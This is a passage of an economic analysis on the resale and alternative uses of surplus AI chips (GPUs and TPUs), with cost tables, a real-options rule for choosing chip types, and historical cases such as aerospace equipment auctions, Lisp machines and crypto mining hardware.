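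Scientists can also change their methods. In *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, Dongarra, Reed and Gannon expect future simulations to use FP64 only where accuracy depends on it. In iterative refinement, for example, a program finds a rough solution in low precision, then repeatedly measures the error in high precision and corrects it. The paper also describes AI weather models that produce a ten-day forecast in seconds instead of hours. Every AI chip can run models of that kind, but this work counts as AI demand.

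### Science on TPUs

TPUs have no native FP64, but researchers have used them for serious scientific work. In *Large Scale Distributed Linear Algebra With Tensor Processing Units*, Lewis, Beall and colleagues (2021) used Google's third-generation TPUs for the matrix operations behind many simulations. They put the speed of a full system of 1,024 chips at about 21,000 teraflops in 32-bit arithmetic. It could multiply two matrices with more than a million rows and columns in about two minutes, and solve a system of a million linear equations in about 20 minutes. They extrapolated these times from runs on a quarter of the system, but the speed per chip hardly fell as they added chips.

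A companion paper describes the group's quantum simulations of up to 38 qubits on a full system, which means tracking 2<sup>38</sup>, or about 275 billion, numbers at once. Other Google researchers wrote Swirl-LM, a fluid-dynamics program for TPUs, and applied it to wildfires. These problems suit the hardware because their data sit on regular grids or in large dense tables, and the program can fix the size of every table in advance.

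The third-generation TPU multiplies 16-bit numbers, so higher precision takes much more computing. A 32-bit result takes about six times as much, and Lewis and colleagues put emulated double precision at 11 times the 32-bit figure. That leaves about 1.9 teraflops per chip, a tenth of the peak FP64 rate of an A100 from the same period. Newer TPUs might do better with the Ozaki method. Trillium's INT8 rate of 1,836 trillion operations a second, divided among 14 multiplications, gives a theoretical ceiling of about 130 teraflops. Splitting and reassembling the numbers would reduce that considerably, because TPUs have weak general-purpose units.

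The TPU results disprove the claim that specialised AI chips are useless outside AI, but they are weaker evidence that surplus TPUs would find buyers there. Lewis and colleagues, who worked at Alphabet, had to choose or adapt algorithms to suit the chip. For one common matrix routine, they replaced the usual method because it needed too many operations on single numbers. A laboratory with decades-old simulation code would need to do similar work before it could use TPUs at all, whereas an H100 may already run the code.

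### Engineering, film, games and the rest

| Work | H100 and B200 | B300 | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 simulation | Good | Poor, except large matrix products | Poor, except large matrix products |
| 32-bit engineering | Good | Good | Possible after a rewrite |
| Film rendering | Fair | Fair | Impractical |
| Cloud gaming | Very poor | Very poor | Impossible in practice |
| Databases | Good | Good | Poor |
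| Video encoding | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Cryptocurrency | Possible, pays little | Possible, pays little | Poor |

*Engineering* firms simulate crashes, airflow and the behaviour of materials. Some of this work needs 64-bit precision (FP64), but many programs have a 32-bit mode that is accurate enough for design work, and simulations of molecules mostly use 32-bit numbers. For 32-bit work, a B300 is as good as a B200, with 75 teraflops each. Engineers generally use commercial packages written for CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so a TPU owner would first have to persuade the software companies to support TPUs. Licences can also cost more than the computers, in which case even free chips would cut the total bill by less than half.

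*Film rendering* means calculating how light travels through a scene. Studios use both CPUs and GPUs for it. An H100 can trace rays of light with ordinary code, and its 80 GB of memory helps with large scenes. But it lacks the dedicated ray-tracing circuits of gaming and workstation cards, which cost far less. Studios would use H100s if the price were low enough, mainly for scenes that don't fit on a smaller card.

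*Cloud gaming* services draw a game in a data centre and stream the pictures to the player. H100s would be unsuitable for this at any price, because data-centre GPUs have almost none of the necessary hardware. Only two of the H100's 66 clusters of cores can run the programs that draw images, and the chip has no video encoder. The computers also have to be near the players, who notice delays.

*Databases* are a better match. Searching, sorting and joining large tables requires fast memory and many simple operations at once, but not FP64. The B200 and B300 also have a circuit for decompressing data. TPUs do badly at this work because they are slow at sorting and at reading scattered data. Most companies are satisfied running their databases on CPUs, which is an obstacle for GPU owners. A GPU is worth the cost when the queries are heavy and the data can reach it quickly enough.

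*Video* services mostly need encoders. Data-centre GPUs of this class can decode video but lack encoders. Nvidia sells smaller, cheaper GPUs that do both, and Google designed its own chip for YouTube.

*Cryptocurrency* mining was a large market for GPUs until Ethereum stopped using miners in 2022. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that no GPU can compete with. GPUs can still mine smaller coins, but a coin's software typically issues a set amount per day however many machines take part, so a million extra GPUs would mostly divide the same income among more owners.

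### How much of the fleet this work could absorb

Dongarra and colleagues describe scientific computing as an increasingly "specialized, policy-driven niche" that depends on hardware made for larger markets. The four hyperscalers' computing equipment for 2026 costs about $490 billion, enough to buy nearly 12 million GPUs at the $3 million per 72-GPU rack that Carpinelli and colleagues estimate. El Capitan, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, has about 44,500 accelerators, or 0.4% of that number.

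The fleet also includes earlier purchases. Since spending almost doubled in a year, the equipment from 2025 and 2026 cost roughly $750 billion in total, equivalent to 18 million GPUs. This estimate covers only the four hyperscalers and counts CPUs, storage and specialised chips as if they were GPUs.

Non-AI spending is harder to estimate, because market figures for supercomputing now combine simulation and AI. The table therefore includes several possible amounts. The second column uses a price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, which would repay the cost of a GB200 rack over six years. The third uses 30 cents, which would only cover the rack's running costs.

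| Non-AI spending that moves to the fleet, per year | Share of fleet at $1.50 an hour | Share of fleet at 30 cents an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 2% | 11% |
| $10 billion | 4% | 21% |
| $20 billion | 8% | 42% |
| $40 billion | 17% | 85% |

El Capitan's contract price was about $600 million, so $20 billion a year would buy more than 30 such machines. That is probably more than all non-AI users could redirect to AI chips, because some need graphics hardware or native FP64, some have just bought new machines, and part of every computing budget goes on staff and software. With $5–10 billion a year, non-AI work could absorb about 2–4% of the fleet at prices that repay the investment, and 11–21% at prices that only cover keeping the machines running. These amounts are assumptions, but non-AI spending would have to be many times larger for most owners to recover their investment.

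Lower prices would create some new demand. A university with a fixed grant could run five times as many simulations if the price fell from $1.50 to 30 cents, but it would still pay the chips' owners the same amount. The owners' income would rise only if customers increased their budgets. Companies might spend more where simulation replaces expensive physical tests.

Nvidia is more hopeful. A spokesperson said that older chips are later used for running AI models, general supercomputing and other work in different kinds of data centres. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar accepts the logic but doubts that there are enough buyers, since the market for older chips did not grow in step with Nvidia's AI sales. Running AI models is also by far the largest of these second uses, and if AI demand itself fell, it would shrink along with the chips' first use.

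### When to switch off an H100

Like the GB200 rack, an H100 is worth running as long as it earns more per hour than the owner would save by switching it off. The owner would save on electricity, cooling, any space they can give up, and some staff and repairs. The example below assumes electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a lease at $150 per kilowatt per month. An eight-GPU H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per GPU.

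| Cost | How calculated | Cents per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.275 kW × 8 cents | 10 |
| Cooling and power losses | 30% of electricity | 3 |
| Staff, repairs and network | Assumed | 10 |
| **Shutdown point in the owner's building** | | **23** |
| Leased space | 1.275 kW × $150 ÷ 730 hours | 26 |
| **Shutdown point in leased space** | | **49** |

An owner with years left on a lease has to pay for the space anyway, so the shutdown point is 23 cents until the lease ends and 49 cents afterwards. Doubling the price of electricity would add 13 cents. If customers use the chip for only 60% of the hours, each paid hour has to bring in 38 cents in the owner's building, or a little less because an idle chip draws less power.

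For FP64 work, a surplus H100 is worth about 31 cents an hour to a laboratory that could buy a new AMD MI300X instead. The Next Platform estimated in early 2025 that the MI300X cost about $22,500 and gave 81.7 teraflops of FP64 on its general-purpose cores. Over five years of constant use, the purchase price comes to 51 cents an hour, and running the chip might add 25 cents, for a total of 76 cents. The H100 is worth less because it gives only 33.5 teraflops. If the work depends on memory speed, the H100 is worth nearly 50 cents an hour, because it has a bit under two thirds of the MI300X's bandwidth.

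Scientific work can therefore cover an H100's running costs, at least in a building its owner already has, but will contribute little towards its purchase price. By the same measure, the FP64 speed of a B200 is worth about 34 cents an hour and a B300's about 1 cent, so a B300 would depend on emulation or 32-bit work. Including the rest of the MI300X's server would raise these values somewhat, and laboratories that need a chip only occasionally would pay more to avoid owning one. The MI430X will probably lower the values.

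In December 2025, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. Kshirsagar thinks rents had already fallen to running costs plus a small margin by then, but the arithmetic above doesn't support this. Even in leased space, an H100's rent would leave about $1.60 an hour towards the purchase price, interest and idle time. That may have been too little for a good return, but the rent was far above the level at which an owner should switch the chip off.

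Kshirsagar's argument about electricity is stronger. If a data centre cannot get more power, an old chip uses power that a newer one could use to earn more, so the owner should replace it well before its income falls to 23 cents. This applies when power is scarce and customers are waiting. If AI demand fell far enough to leave racks empty, there would be spare power, and the old chips could stay on until they no longer covered their own costs.

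### Getting the chips to the work

Surplus GPUs in a GB200 or GB300 rack also share a high-speed network and liquid cooling. Each rack draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs well over a tonne. Many university computer rooms have air-cooled racks that draw 10 or 20 kilowatts, so they would need new pipes, power lines and perhaps stronger floors to house one. Selling the GPUs individually is hardly practical, because they sit on boards made for the rack.

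Buyers who already have suitable buildings are mostly cloud companies, and Kshirsagar points out that these would often be the same firms that have too many chips. Owners don't need such a buyer if they leave the racks in place and rent them out over the internet. That works for simulations, film rendering and other jobs that can wait, even at a remote site chosen for cheap electricity. It works less well if the customer has petabytes of data stored elsewhere, or if rules forbid moving the data.

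Eight-GPU servers are easier to sell. Nvidia offers the B300 in a system that fits traditional enterprise racks, and most H100s are in servers of this size. A laboratory with a modest computer room could install either, though the H100 is the better choice for FP64 work.

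## When flexibility is worth its price

Work outside AI could keep some surplus GPUs running, but it would recover little of their cost. A buyer therefore has to judge whether a GPU's flexibility is worth its extra price. Economists have studied the same choice for factory machines, electric motors and aircraft.

### Asset specificity

Snyder (2024), in *Asset Specificity*, measures how specific an asset is by the value it loses when moved to its next best use. An iPhone plug is specific because it doesn't fit an Android phone. A baker's van is much less specific, since it would suit a florist almost as well.

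The economist Oliver Williamson used this idea to explain why companies make some things and buy others. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) distinguishes between generic and specific assets. If a supplier's assets are generic, an ordinary contract works well, because each side can find another partner. If they are specific, buyer and supplier depend on each other, and no contract can provide for everything that might happen. When something important changes, one side may take advantage of the other. The case for keeping both stages of production inside one company grows as the assets become more specific and the likely shocks larger.

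Google's TPU fits this account fairly well. Google designed it for its own use, and its flagship outside customer is Anthropic, in which it had already invested. According to Patel and colleagues, Google accepted a non-voting stake, capped at 15%, to spread the use of TPUs. Nvidia sells its more generic GPUs on the open market. It also invests in some of its customers, but Patel and colleagues think it does so to defend its position without cutting prices.

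Williamson also argued that firms should use debt to finance assets that can be redeployed and equity to finance the rest. On this argument, GPUs would be better collateral than TPUs if they are easier to redeploy.

A chip can be specific to a particular user as well as to a type of work. TPUs are partly specific to Anthropic because it has specialist engineers. GPUs are less specific to any one AI company, but still fairly specific to AI.

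### Flexibility as an option

The owner of a chip can keep it on AI work, move it to other work or switch it off. If the chip would earn A from AI work over its remaining life, or B from other work, both after running costs, and moving it to other work would cost c, the chip is worth the largest of A, B − c and zero. The cost of switching includes new software, moving data and time spent idle.

Economists call this a real option, a right to change course that the owner need not use. *Real Options*, a text on investment in telecommunications, starts with the usual calculation, a project's expected cash flows under a fixed plan minus their cost, and adds the value of being able to change the plan.

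Options are worth more when the future is less certain. Suppose a chip's other work is worth 40 and switching to it costs 15, so the owner can always get 25 by switching. If the AI work is certain to be worth 50, the owner will never switch, and the option to do so is worth nothing. If the AI work is equally likely to be worth 100 or zero, its average value is still 50, but the owner can switch in the bad case and get 25 instead of nothing. This raises the chip's average value to 62.5, so the option is worth 12.5.

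This assumes that the other work still pays 25 after AI demand has gone. If the same event cuts that figure to 10, the option is worth only 5. The option is worth most when the event that ends AI demand doesn't also lower what the other work pays.

### A rule for choosing a chip

Suppose a company needs a certain amount of AI computing and can buy either GPUs or specialised chips. Let K be the cost of one unit of AI capacity, with G marking the GPU and A the specialised chip. Three things can happen:

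- AI demand vanishes, with probability p, and the capacity is worth S.
- AI demand continues but the work changes kind, with probability q, and the capacity is worth W.
- AI demand continues in its present form, and the capacity is worth V.

V is the same for both chips, because the comparison is between equal amounts of AI capacity. The expected profit from the GPU is therefore

(1 − p − q)V + pS<sub>G</sub> + qW<sub>G</sub> − K<sub>G</sub>

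and the formula for the specialised chip is the same with A in place of G. When one is subtracted from the other, V drops out. The GPU is the better choice if

p(S<sub>G</sub> − S<sub>A</sub>) + q(W<sub>G</sub> − W<sub>A</sub>) > K<sub>G</sub> − K<sub>A</sub>

The left side is the average return from flexibility, and the right side is the premium the buyer pays for it. The numbers below are illustrative, with the GPU's cost set at 100.

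| | GPU | Specialised chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (K) | 100 | 80 |
| Value if AI demand vanishes (S) | 25 | 5 |
| Value if AI work changes kind (W) | 70 | 30 |

If there is a 30% chance that AI demand vanishes and no chance that the work changes, flexibility has an expected return of 0.3 × 20 = 6. The premium is 20, so the specialised chip is the better choice. A higher chance of demand vanishing would not make the GPU better, because even if it were certain to vanish, flexibility would return 20, which only equals the premium.

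A 40% chance that the type of work changes adds 0.4 × 40 = 16 to the expected return from flexibility. The total is then 22, so the GPU is worth its premium. In this example, most of that return comes from possible changes within AI.

If AI demand vanishes, the GPU's owner loses 100 − 25 = 75 and the specialised chip's owner loses 80 − 5 = 75. The losses are equal because the GPU, which keeps a quarter of its cost while the specialised chip keeps only a sixteenth, also cost 20 more to buy.

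The result depends heavily on W<sub>A</sub>, which varies among specialised chips. With the same probabilities, the GPU is worth its premium only if the specialised chip would keep a value of less than 35 after a change of work. TPUs might well keep more, judging by how older ones handled the move to large language models. If a TPU kept 60, flexibility would return only 10. A single-model chip such as Taalas's HC1 might keep no value in either event, in which case flexibility would return 35.5.

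A company can also apply the rule separately to each type of work. If the chance of a change is 10% for answering routine requests, a GPU's flexibility returns 10, and specialised chips are the better choice. If the chance is 60% for research on new models, flexibility returns 30, and GPUs are better. This may be one reason several hyperscalers own both.

### Buying now or waiting

The rule compares two chips, but a company can also wait before buying either. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck argue that standard theories of investment overlook the value of waiting. Because most investments are hard to reverse and the future is uncertain, a company can benefit from learning more before it commits its money, although it will never know everything.

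In the example with p = 0.3 and q = 0, suppose a company could find out within a year whether AI demand will vanish. Waiting would avoid a 30% chance of losing 75, which is worth 22.5 on average. But there is a 70% chance that demand holds up, in which case the company would miss a year's income by waiting. Waiting is better only if that income is less than 22.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 32.

The answer is the same for both chips because their owners would lose the same amount. According to *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, a company is generally more willing to invest if it can sell the asset later, and less willing if it can expand later. A GPU's higher salvage value should therefore encourage companies to buy early, but here its higher price cancels that effect.

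A company that waits to buy GPUs during a shortage gives up rental income. Friedman's *The GPU Risk No One is Managing* assumes a GPU costs $25,000. At the December 2025 rent of $2.10 an hour, a fully rented H100 in its owner's building earned about $16,000 a year after running costs. That is about two thirds of the assumed price, and twice the break-even figure of 32 per 100. A company could therefore see a serious risk of collapse and still have good reason to buy immediately.

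### What GPUs and TPUs cost

The premium of 20 in the example is not far from some published estimates. In November 2025, before Nvidia's Rubin came out, Patel and colleagues modelled the total cost of owning Google's Ironwood TPU and Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. They estimated that Google's own cost per TPU was about 44% lower than the cost of a GB200. For outside customers, who also pay Google's profit margin, the saving was up to 30% against a GB200 and 41% against a GB300.

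These figures are per chip, and Ironwood has about 10% less peak arithmetic performance than a GB200, so a fair comparison divides Ironwood's cost by 0.9. Purchase prices provide another check. Patel and colleagues value Anthropic's 400,000 purchased TPUs at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 each. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a 72-GPU GB200 rack costs $3 million, or nearly $42,000 per GPU.

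The last column below shows how likely a change of work would have to be for the GPU to be worth its premium, with p kept at 0.3 and the illustrative values for S and W.

| Comparison | TPU cost if GPU = 100 | GPU premium | Required q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80 | 20 | 0.35 |
| Renting from Google, against a GB200 | 78 | 22 | 0.40 |
| Buying racks, against a GB200 | 67 | 33 | 0.68 |
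| Renting from Google, against a GB300 | 63 | 37 | None high enough |
| Google's own cost, against a GB200 | 62 | 38 | None high enough |

In the last two rows, q would have to exceed 0.7, which is impossible because p and q can't add up to more than one. On these estimates, Google would be wrong to buy GPUs for work that its TPUs do well, but the choice is closer for an outside customer.

The GB300 row assumes that customers use the same share of each chip's peak arithmetic speed. Patel and colleagues calculate that for Anthropic, the same work would cost as much on a rented TPU running at 19% of its peak as on a GB300 running at 30%. At the 40% they think Anthropic can reach, the TPU would cost about 48% as much as the GB300. A customer whose weaker software reached only 15% would pay about 27% more on the TPU than on the more flexible GB300.

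Total cost also includes electricity and other running costs, which make up about a fifth of the total for a GB200 rack. An owner can stop paying these by switching the chip off. A customer who rents a TPU gets no salvage value, and has to compare the length of the contract with how long the work is likely to last.

Little of the GPU's premium pays for the circuits that make it flexible. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it charges roughly four times what its products cost to make. Broadcom, which helps Google design the TPU, also earns a substantial margin, but a smaller one than Nvidia's. Nvidia could therefore shrink the premium by lowering its prices. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it had installed any TPUs, because it could threaten to switch. Few other buyers have OpenAI's bargaining power, but if they could get the same saving,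 a GPU would cost them 70 on this scale, less than a TPU rented from Google at 78.

### How many chips justify a special design

A specialised chip can only be cheap if enough customers share the cost of designing it. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) calculate how many customers are enough in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. They compare specialised chips with CPUs, which they call universal processors. They class GPUs as specialised and TPUs as more specialised, so their numbers don't settle the choice between the two, but much of their reasoning applies to that choice too.

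In their model, the specialised chip is faster at first but also more expensive. For the same money, a buyer could get a series of universal chips over T years, each better than the one before. The specialised chip stays as it is. It is the better purchase if it does more work over the T years, which requires

P<sub>s</sub> ÷ P<sub>u</sub> ≥ ((1 + λ)<sup>T</sup> − 1) ÷ (T ln(1 + λ))

P<sub>s</sub> and P<sub>u</sub> are the starting speeds of the specialised and universal chips, and λ is the universal chip's yearly improvement in performance per dollar. T depends on the number of specialised chips made, N:

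T = (m ÷ 2) × (1 + F ÷ (κN))

Buyers keep a universal chip for m years, designing the specialised chip costs F, and making one chip of either type costs κ. Thompson and Spanuth use m = 4, F = $30 million and κ = $50. The table gives the number of chips at which a specialised design breaks even.

| Speed advantage | Universal chips improve 48% a year (2000–04) | 8% a year (2008–13) |
|---|---|---|
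| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

When universal chips improved quickly, they soon overtook most specialised ones. Once progress slowed, specialised designs paid off at much lower volumes.

Thompson and Spanuth compare this with the history of electric motors. Early in the 20th century, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. General-purpose motors didn't become powerful and cheap quickly enough to suit every appliance, so manufacturers built a different motor into each one.

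The model leaves out the risk that a specialised chip's work will disappear. A chip that is twice as fast breaks even at 81,000 units only if its owner uses it for nearly 17 years. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that its work ends, while a universal chip could move to equally valuable work. On average, the specialised chip would then do less than half the work it would have done over the full period, and it would need to be more than four times as fast to break even.

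High volumes largely remove this problem. With a million chips and 8% yearly improvement, T falls to just over three years and a speed advantage of 13% is enough. Anthropic's agreement with Google alone covers a million TPUs. AI chips cost far more to design and make than the chips in the model, but even a $1 billion design cost, spread over that order, would add only $1,000 per TPU.

Two other assumptions fit AI chips less well. GPUs have been improving much faster than CPUs did in 2008–13, so any one specialised chip keeps a useful lead for less time. But Google keeps replacing its TPUs, so buyers of specialised chips can also upgrade to better ones.

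If AI demand fell, each new TPU design would have fewer buyers to share its cost. Google could probably afford to keep designing chips, but a start-up might not, and its customers would then lose software support. Thompson and Spanuth give the example of the Cell processor from IBM, Sony and Toshiba, which found its first major use in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. The companies discontinued the line three years later, partly because it was hard to program.

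Thompson and Spanuth also estimate that rewriting software for a specialised processor costs $11 a line, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines. That cost would reduce the amount a laboratory could offer for surplus TPUs. It also discourages a company that has moved its software to TPUs from going back to GPUs.

### When every owner sells at once

The worked example assumes that a GPU is still worth 25 after AI demand disappears. That may be true for one owner who sells while others keep theirs, but if every owner turns to the same non-AI work, the price falls.

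*Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) explains why such fire sales are so costly. The companies that would normally pay the most for an asset are others in the same industry. If the whole industry is in trouble, they have no money to spare and may be selling too, so the asset sells for less than it is worth in its best use. Shleifer and Vishny count this as a cost of borrowing, because a company with heavy debts may have to sell at such a time.

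If a fire sale cuts S<sub>G</sub> from 25 to 10 and leaves S<sub>A</sub> at 5, the GPU's owner loses 90 and the specialised chip's owner loses 75. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, flexibility returns 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 17.5, which is less than the premium of 20, so the specialised chip becomes the better choice. The GPU is the better choice only if S<sub>G</sub> stays above about 18. Even if the specialised chip became worthless, flexibility would return 19 with S<sub>G</sub> at 10, still slightly less than the premium.

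Buyers who pay extra for a GPU because it has a second use can therefore collectively make that fallback worthless. The more buyers do this, the less the second use will earn when they all need it.

A change in AI work could have the opposite effect. If many specialised chips can't do the new work, GPUs become scarcer and W<sub>G</sub> rises. If W<sub>G</sub> rose from 70 to 90, flexibility would return 25.5 even with S<sub>G</sub> at 10, and the GPU would be worth its premium again.

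The figures for scientific computing suggest that 25 is near the top of the plausible range. On those figures, a laboratory might pay 8–27 cents an hour more for an H100 than the chip costs to run in its owner's building. Over three remaining years of constant use, this adds up to $2,100–7,100, or 8–28% of a $25,000 purchase price. This estimate doesn't account for other sellers pushing the price down.

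Friedman gives higher illustrative resale values, $8,000–18,000 for a $25,000 GPU after two and a half years, but assumes that AI companies are still buying. In the same model, a GPU earns about $31,500 a year when its owner uses it 90% of the time, and $11,000 when use falls to 50% and each hour is worth less. That difference is about twice the range of resale values, so keeping a chip busy with AI matters much more to its owner than the price it would later sell for.

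### Evidence from closed aircraft factories

*Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) studied an industry in which many owners did have to sell. American defence spending on aerospace equipment fell steeply after 1988, and many factories closed. Ramey and Shapiro collected the sale records of three in southern California, covering more than 20,000 lots and $18.7 million. For 127 of the more valuable items from one factory, they also knew the original price. They adjusted it for inflation and age to estimate what it would have cost to replace each item in the same condition, then compared that estimate with the sale price.

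On average, sellers received 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost.

| Equipment | Discount from replacement cost |
|---|---|
| Forklifts | 42% |
| Machine tools | 63% |
| Instruments | 63% |
| Miscellaneous | 69% |
| Profilers | 84% |

Profilers are machines that cut large wing and fuselage parts, and few other industries need them. Profiler owners lost twice as large a share of their machines' value as forklift owners did. But even forklifts, which are about as general as factory equipment gets, lost 42% of their value. Each group had only six or seven items, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

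Flexible machines often contain features that only the original industry needs. Ramey and Shapiro describe a wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles an hour. Its new owner rented it for $900 an hour to customers such as bicycle helmet designers, but most customers needed only low speeds and wouldn't pay for more. A GPU's matrix units would likewise be wasted on a database company.

Other aerospace firms paid about 40% more than outsiders for similar equipment, even though their industry was shrinking. They bought a quarter of the equipment sold, about 30 times their share of American spending on new equipment. Other AI companies would likewise probably be the best customers for surplus AI chips, if any could still afford them.

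Aircraft in a growing industry kept their value much better. At Ramey and Shapiro's request, the economist Todd Pulvino ran a similar calculation on 391 aircraft that airlines had sold between 1978 and 1991, and found no significant discount beyond normal ageing. Aircraft have almost no use except flying, but many airlines wanted them. By the same logic, a TPU could hold its value without any use outside AI, as long as AI companies wanted it and could run it.

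In some ways GPU owners would be worse off than the aerospace firms. Aerospace made up less than 1% of private American equipment spending, so the rest of the economy could easily absorb its surplus machines. By contrast, demand for computing outside AI is small relative to the stock of AI chips. An auctioneer also rated aerospace equipment ten out of ten for how easily it could move to other industries, compared with two for steel equipment.

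Ramey and Shapiro learned from one car factory that it had paid 10–15% extra for machine tools that it could easily reconfigure. Patel and colleagues estimate that a GB200 costs about 28% more than a rented TPU of equal capacity, and about 60% more than what the TPU costs Google. The GB200 premiums are high by comparison, though a single factory is thin evidence.

Sellers who could afford to wait did better. One factory's owner had plenty of cash and spent four months selling to chosen buyers before holding an auction. It sold 32% of its equipment, by value, to other aerospace firms. A second owner was deep in debt, went straight to auction and sold less than 5% to aerospace firms. Items in the private sale fetched about 55% more than similar items at auction, partly because more of the buyers were in aerospace.

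Owners can also keep equipment in the hope that demand will return. One of the factories once ran at very low output for almost a decade without selling its machines. Waiting makes more sense for machine tools than for chips. The aerospace equipment lost about 5% of its value a year to age, while a server that Alphabet writes off over six years loses about 17% of its original book value a year.

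## What happened to hardware in earlier collapses of demand

Failed markets for computing hardware are a better guide than aircraft factories to what owners of AI chips might face. Three useful cases are the Lisp machines of the 1980s, cryptocurrency mining in 2022, and the Chinese AI data centres that stood idle in 2024 and 2025.

### Lisp machines

Lisp is a programming language that AI researchers favoured for decades. Its programs build lists that grow and shrink as they run, so the computer has to keep checking what type of data it is handling and recovering memory that the program no longer needs. Most computers of the 1970s did this slowly. In 1974, researchers at MIT's AI laboratory began designing a computer that would do much of this work in hardware. On the early models, four bits of every 32-bit word recorded the type of data in the other 28, according to Graylin, Kjolaas and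 colleagues in *Symbolics, Inc*. Many later customers wanted to build expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

Two companies grew out of the laboratory in 1980, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). According to Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, the market for Lisp machines was worth $200 million in 1986. Symbolics had 58% of it, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%. Graylin and colleagues give Symbolics' revenue for that year and the next two, in millions of dollars:

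| Fiscal year | Products | Services |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 |

Competition from general-purpose computers was one cause of the fall in demand for Lisp machines. In 1988 a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000. A Sun workstation started at $14,000, ran Lisp well enough for development and could do many other jobs. In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Symbolics co-founder Weinreb says Sun caught up because programmers had found ways to run Lisp well on ordinary processors, and workstation makers could buy ever faster and cheaper processors from Intel and Motorola. He says Symbolics found it hard to keep up and was slow to admit it.

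AI demand also fell. Expert systems had disappointed many buyers, and Weinreb dates the backlash to around 1988. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its AI funding in the late 1980s. Graylin and colleagues link many of Symbolics' sales to the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Weinreb thinks they overstate that link, but agrees that DARPA grants ultimately paid for many of the machines.

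The order of events suggests that competition would have driven Lisp machines off the market even if interest in AI had held up. Product revenue fell 19% in fiscal 1987, before the backlash that Weinreb describes. Revenue from training and consulting doubled between 1986 and 1988, so customers were still paying for help with their projects while they bought fewer machines. Graylin and colleagues also consider Sun's workstations the most important cause of the decline. But the evidence is not conclusive, because the market was also close to saturation, and Phillips writes that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one.

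Lisp machines could be used for more than Lisp. They had windows, a mouse and good tools for writing programs in Fortran, C and Ada, although Symbolics hardly advertised these. But they had no particular advantage for such work. A well-written database ran faster on a VAX, a general-purpose computer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and Graylin and colleagues estimate that a Symbolics machine cost perhaps five times as much as a DEC one.

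There was also little software to attract a second group of customers. Symbolics hoped that other companies would write applications for its machines, but according to Weinreb only one, the design-software company ICAD, ever sold a product that ran only on them. Most wanted a computer whose cost could be spread across other programs too. A specialised chip that can technically run other work may also have too little software to attract new customers.

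Phillips reports that the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. That is a fall of about 19% a year. In March 1988 Texas Instruments introduced a cheaper machine, a Lisp processor in an Apple Macintosh, for $15,000–25,000, according to a news article reposted by Horton (1988) in *Re: Symbolics stock*. These are prices for new machines, and they reflect cheaper electronics as well as weak demand.

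The only records of used prices are anecdotes. The Symbolics 3650 cost over $50,000 in 1988. Some time after 2000, a collector called Isildur offered a working one for $800, having bought it as surplus from Symbolics. Another enthusiast, Zabolitzky, passed on a notice about two older Symbolics machines that someone in Minneapolis had to remove within ten days. Sun's customers had more places to sell. When someone asked in June 1990 what used Suns were worth, Graham (1990), in *SUN Computers*, referred them to seven dealers. But a Sun from 1988 would also have been worth very little by 2001.

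Lisp machine makers and their investors took much of the loss. LMI had raised $40 million and filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics had raised more than $70 million in venture funding and lasted until January 1993, partly because it could sell software and services. Expecting to grow, it had signed ten-year office leases in 1986, then struggled to sublet the space. Xerox closed its Lisp business in 1989 and Texas Instruments dropped its machines in 1991, but both companies had plenty of other income. Symbolics' software outlasted its hardware, and by 1999 an ordinary DEC Alpha processor could emulate a Symbolics machine at about the speed of the original chips.

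Today's specialised AI chips differ from Lisp machines in price. Symbolics charged more for its Lisp machines than other companies charged for general-purpose computers, while a TPU costs less than a GPU for the same amount of AI computing. A TPU owner is therefore better protected against a general-purpose chip that catches up, at least while Google has enough customers to pay for new designs.

### Bitcoin machines and graphics cards

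Cryptocurrency miners use computers to guess numbers, and the first miner to find one that satisfies a rule wins new coins. A network's hashrate is the total number of guesses its miners make per second, usually given in terahashes (trillions of guesses) per second, or TH/s. Bitcoin's rule is easy to build into a chip, so Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that do only that calculation. Ethereum's rule required a lot of fast memory, which suited GPUs.

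Bitcoin's price fell steeply in 2022. Miners earned much less for the same work, while electricity became more expensive. The most efficient Bitcoin machines cost $119.25 per terahash in May 2021 and $15.71 in late December 2022, a fall of 87%, according to FXStreet's *Bitcoin ASIC miner prices hovering at lows not seen in years* (2022). Prices for somewhat less efficient machines fell by 89%.

Crypto miners rushed to order machines during the boom, and many of those machines were never used. Sherwood News' *Crypto mining rigs go on deep discount* reports that by September 2022 analysts thought up to 500,000 new machines were in storage in the United States. The largest listed American miners lost $1 billion in the second quarter of that year.

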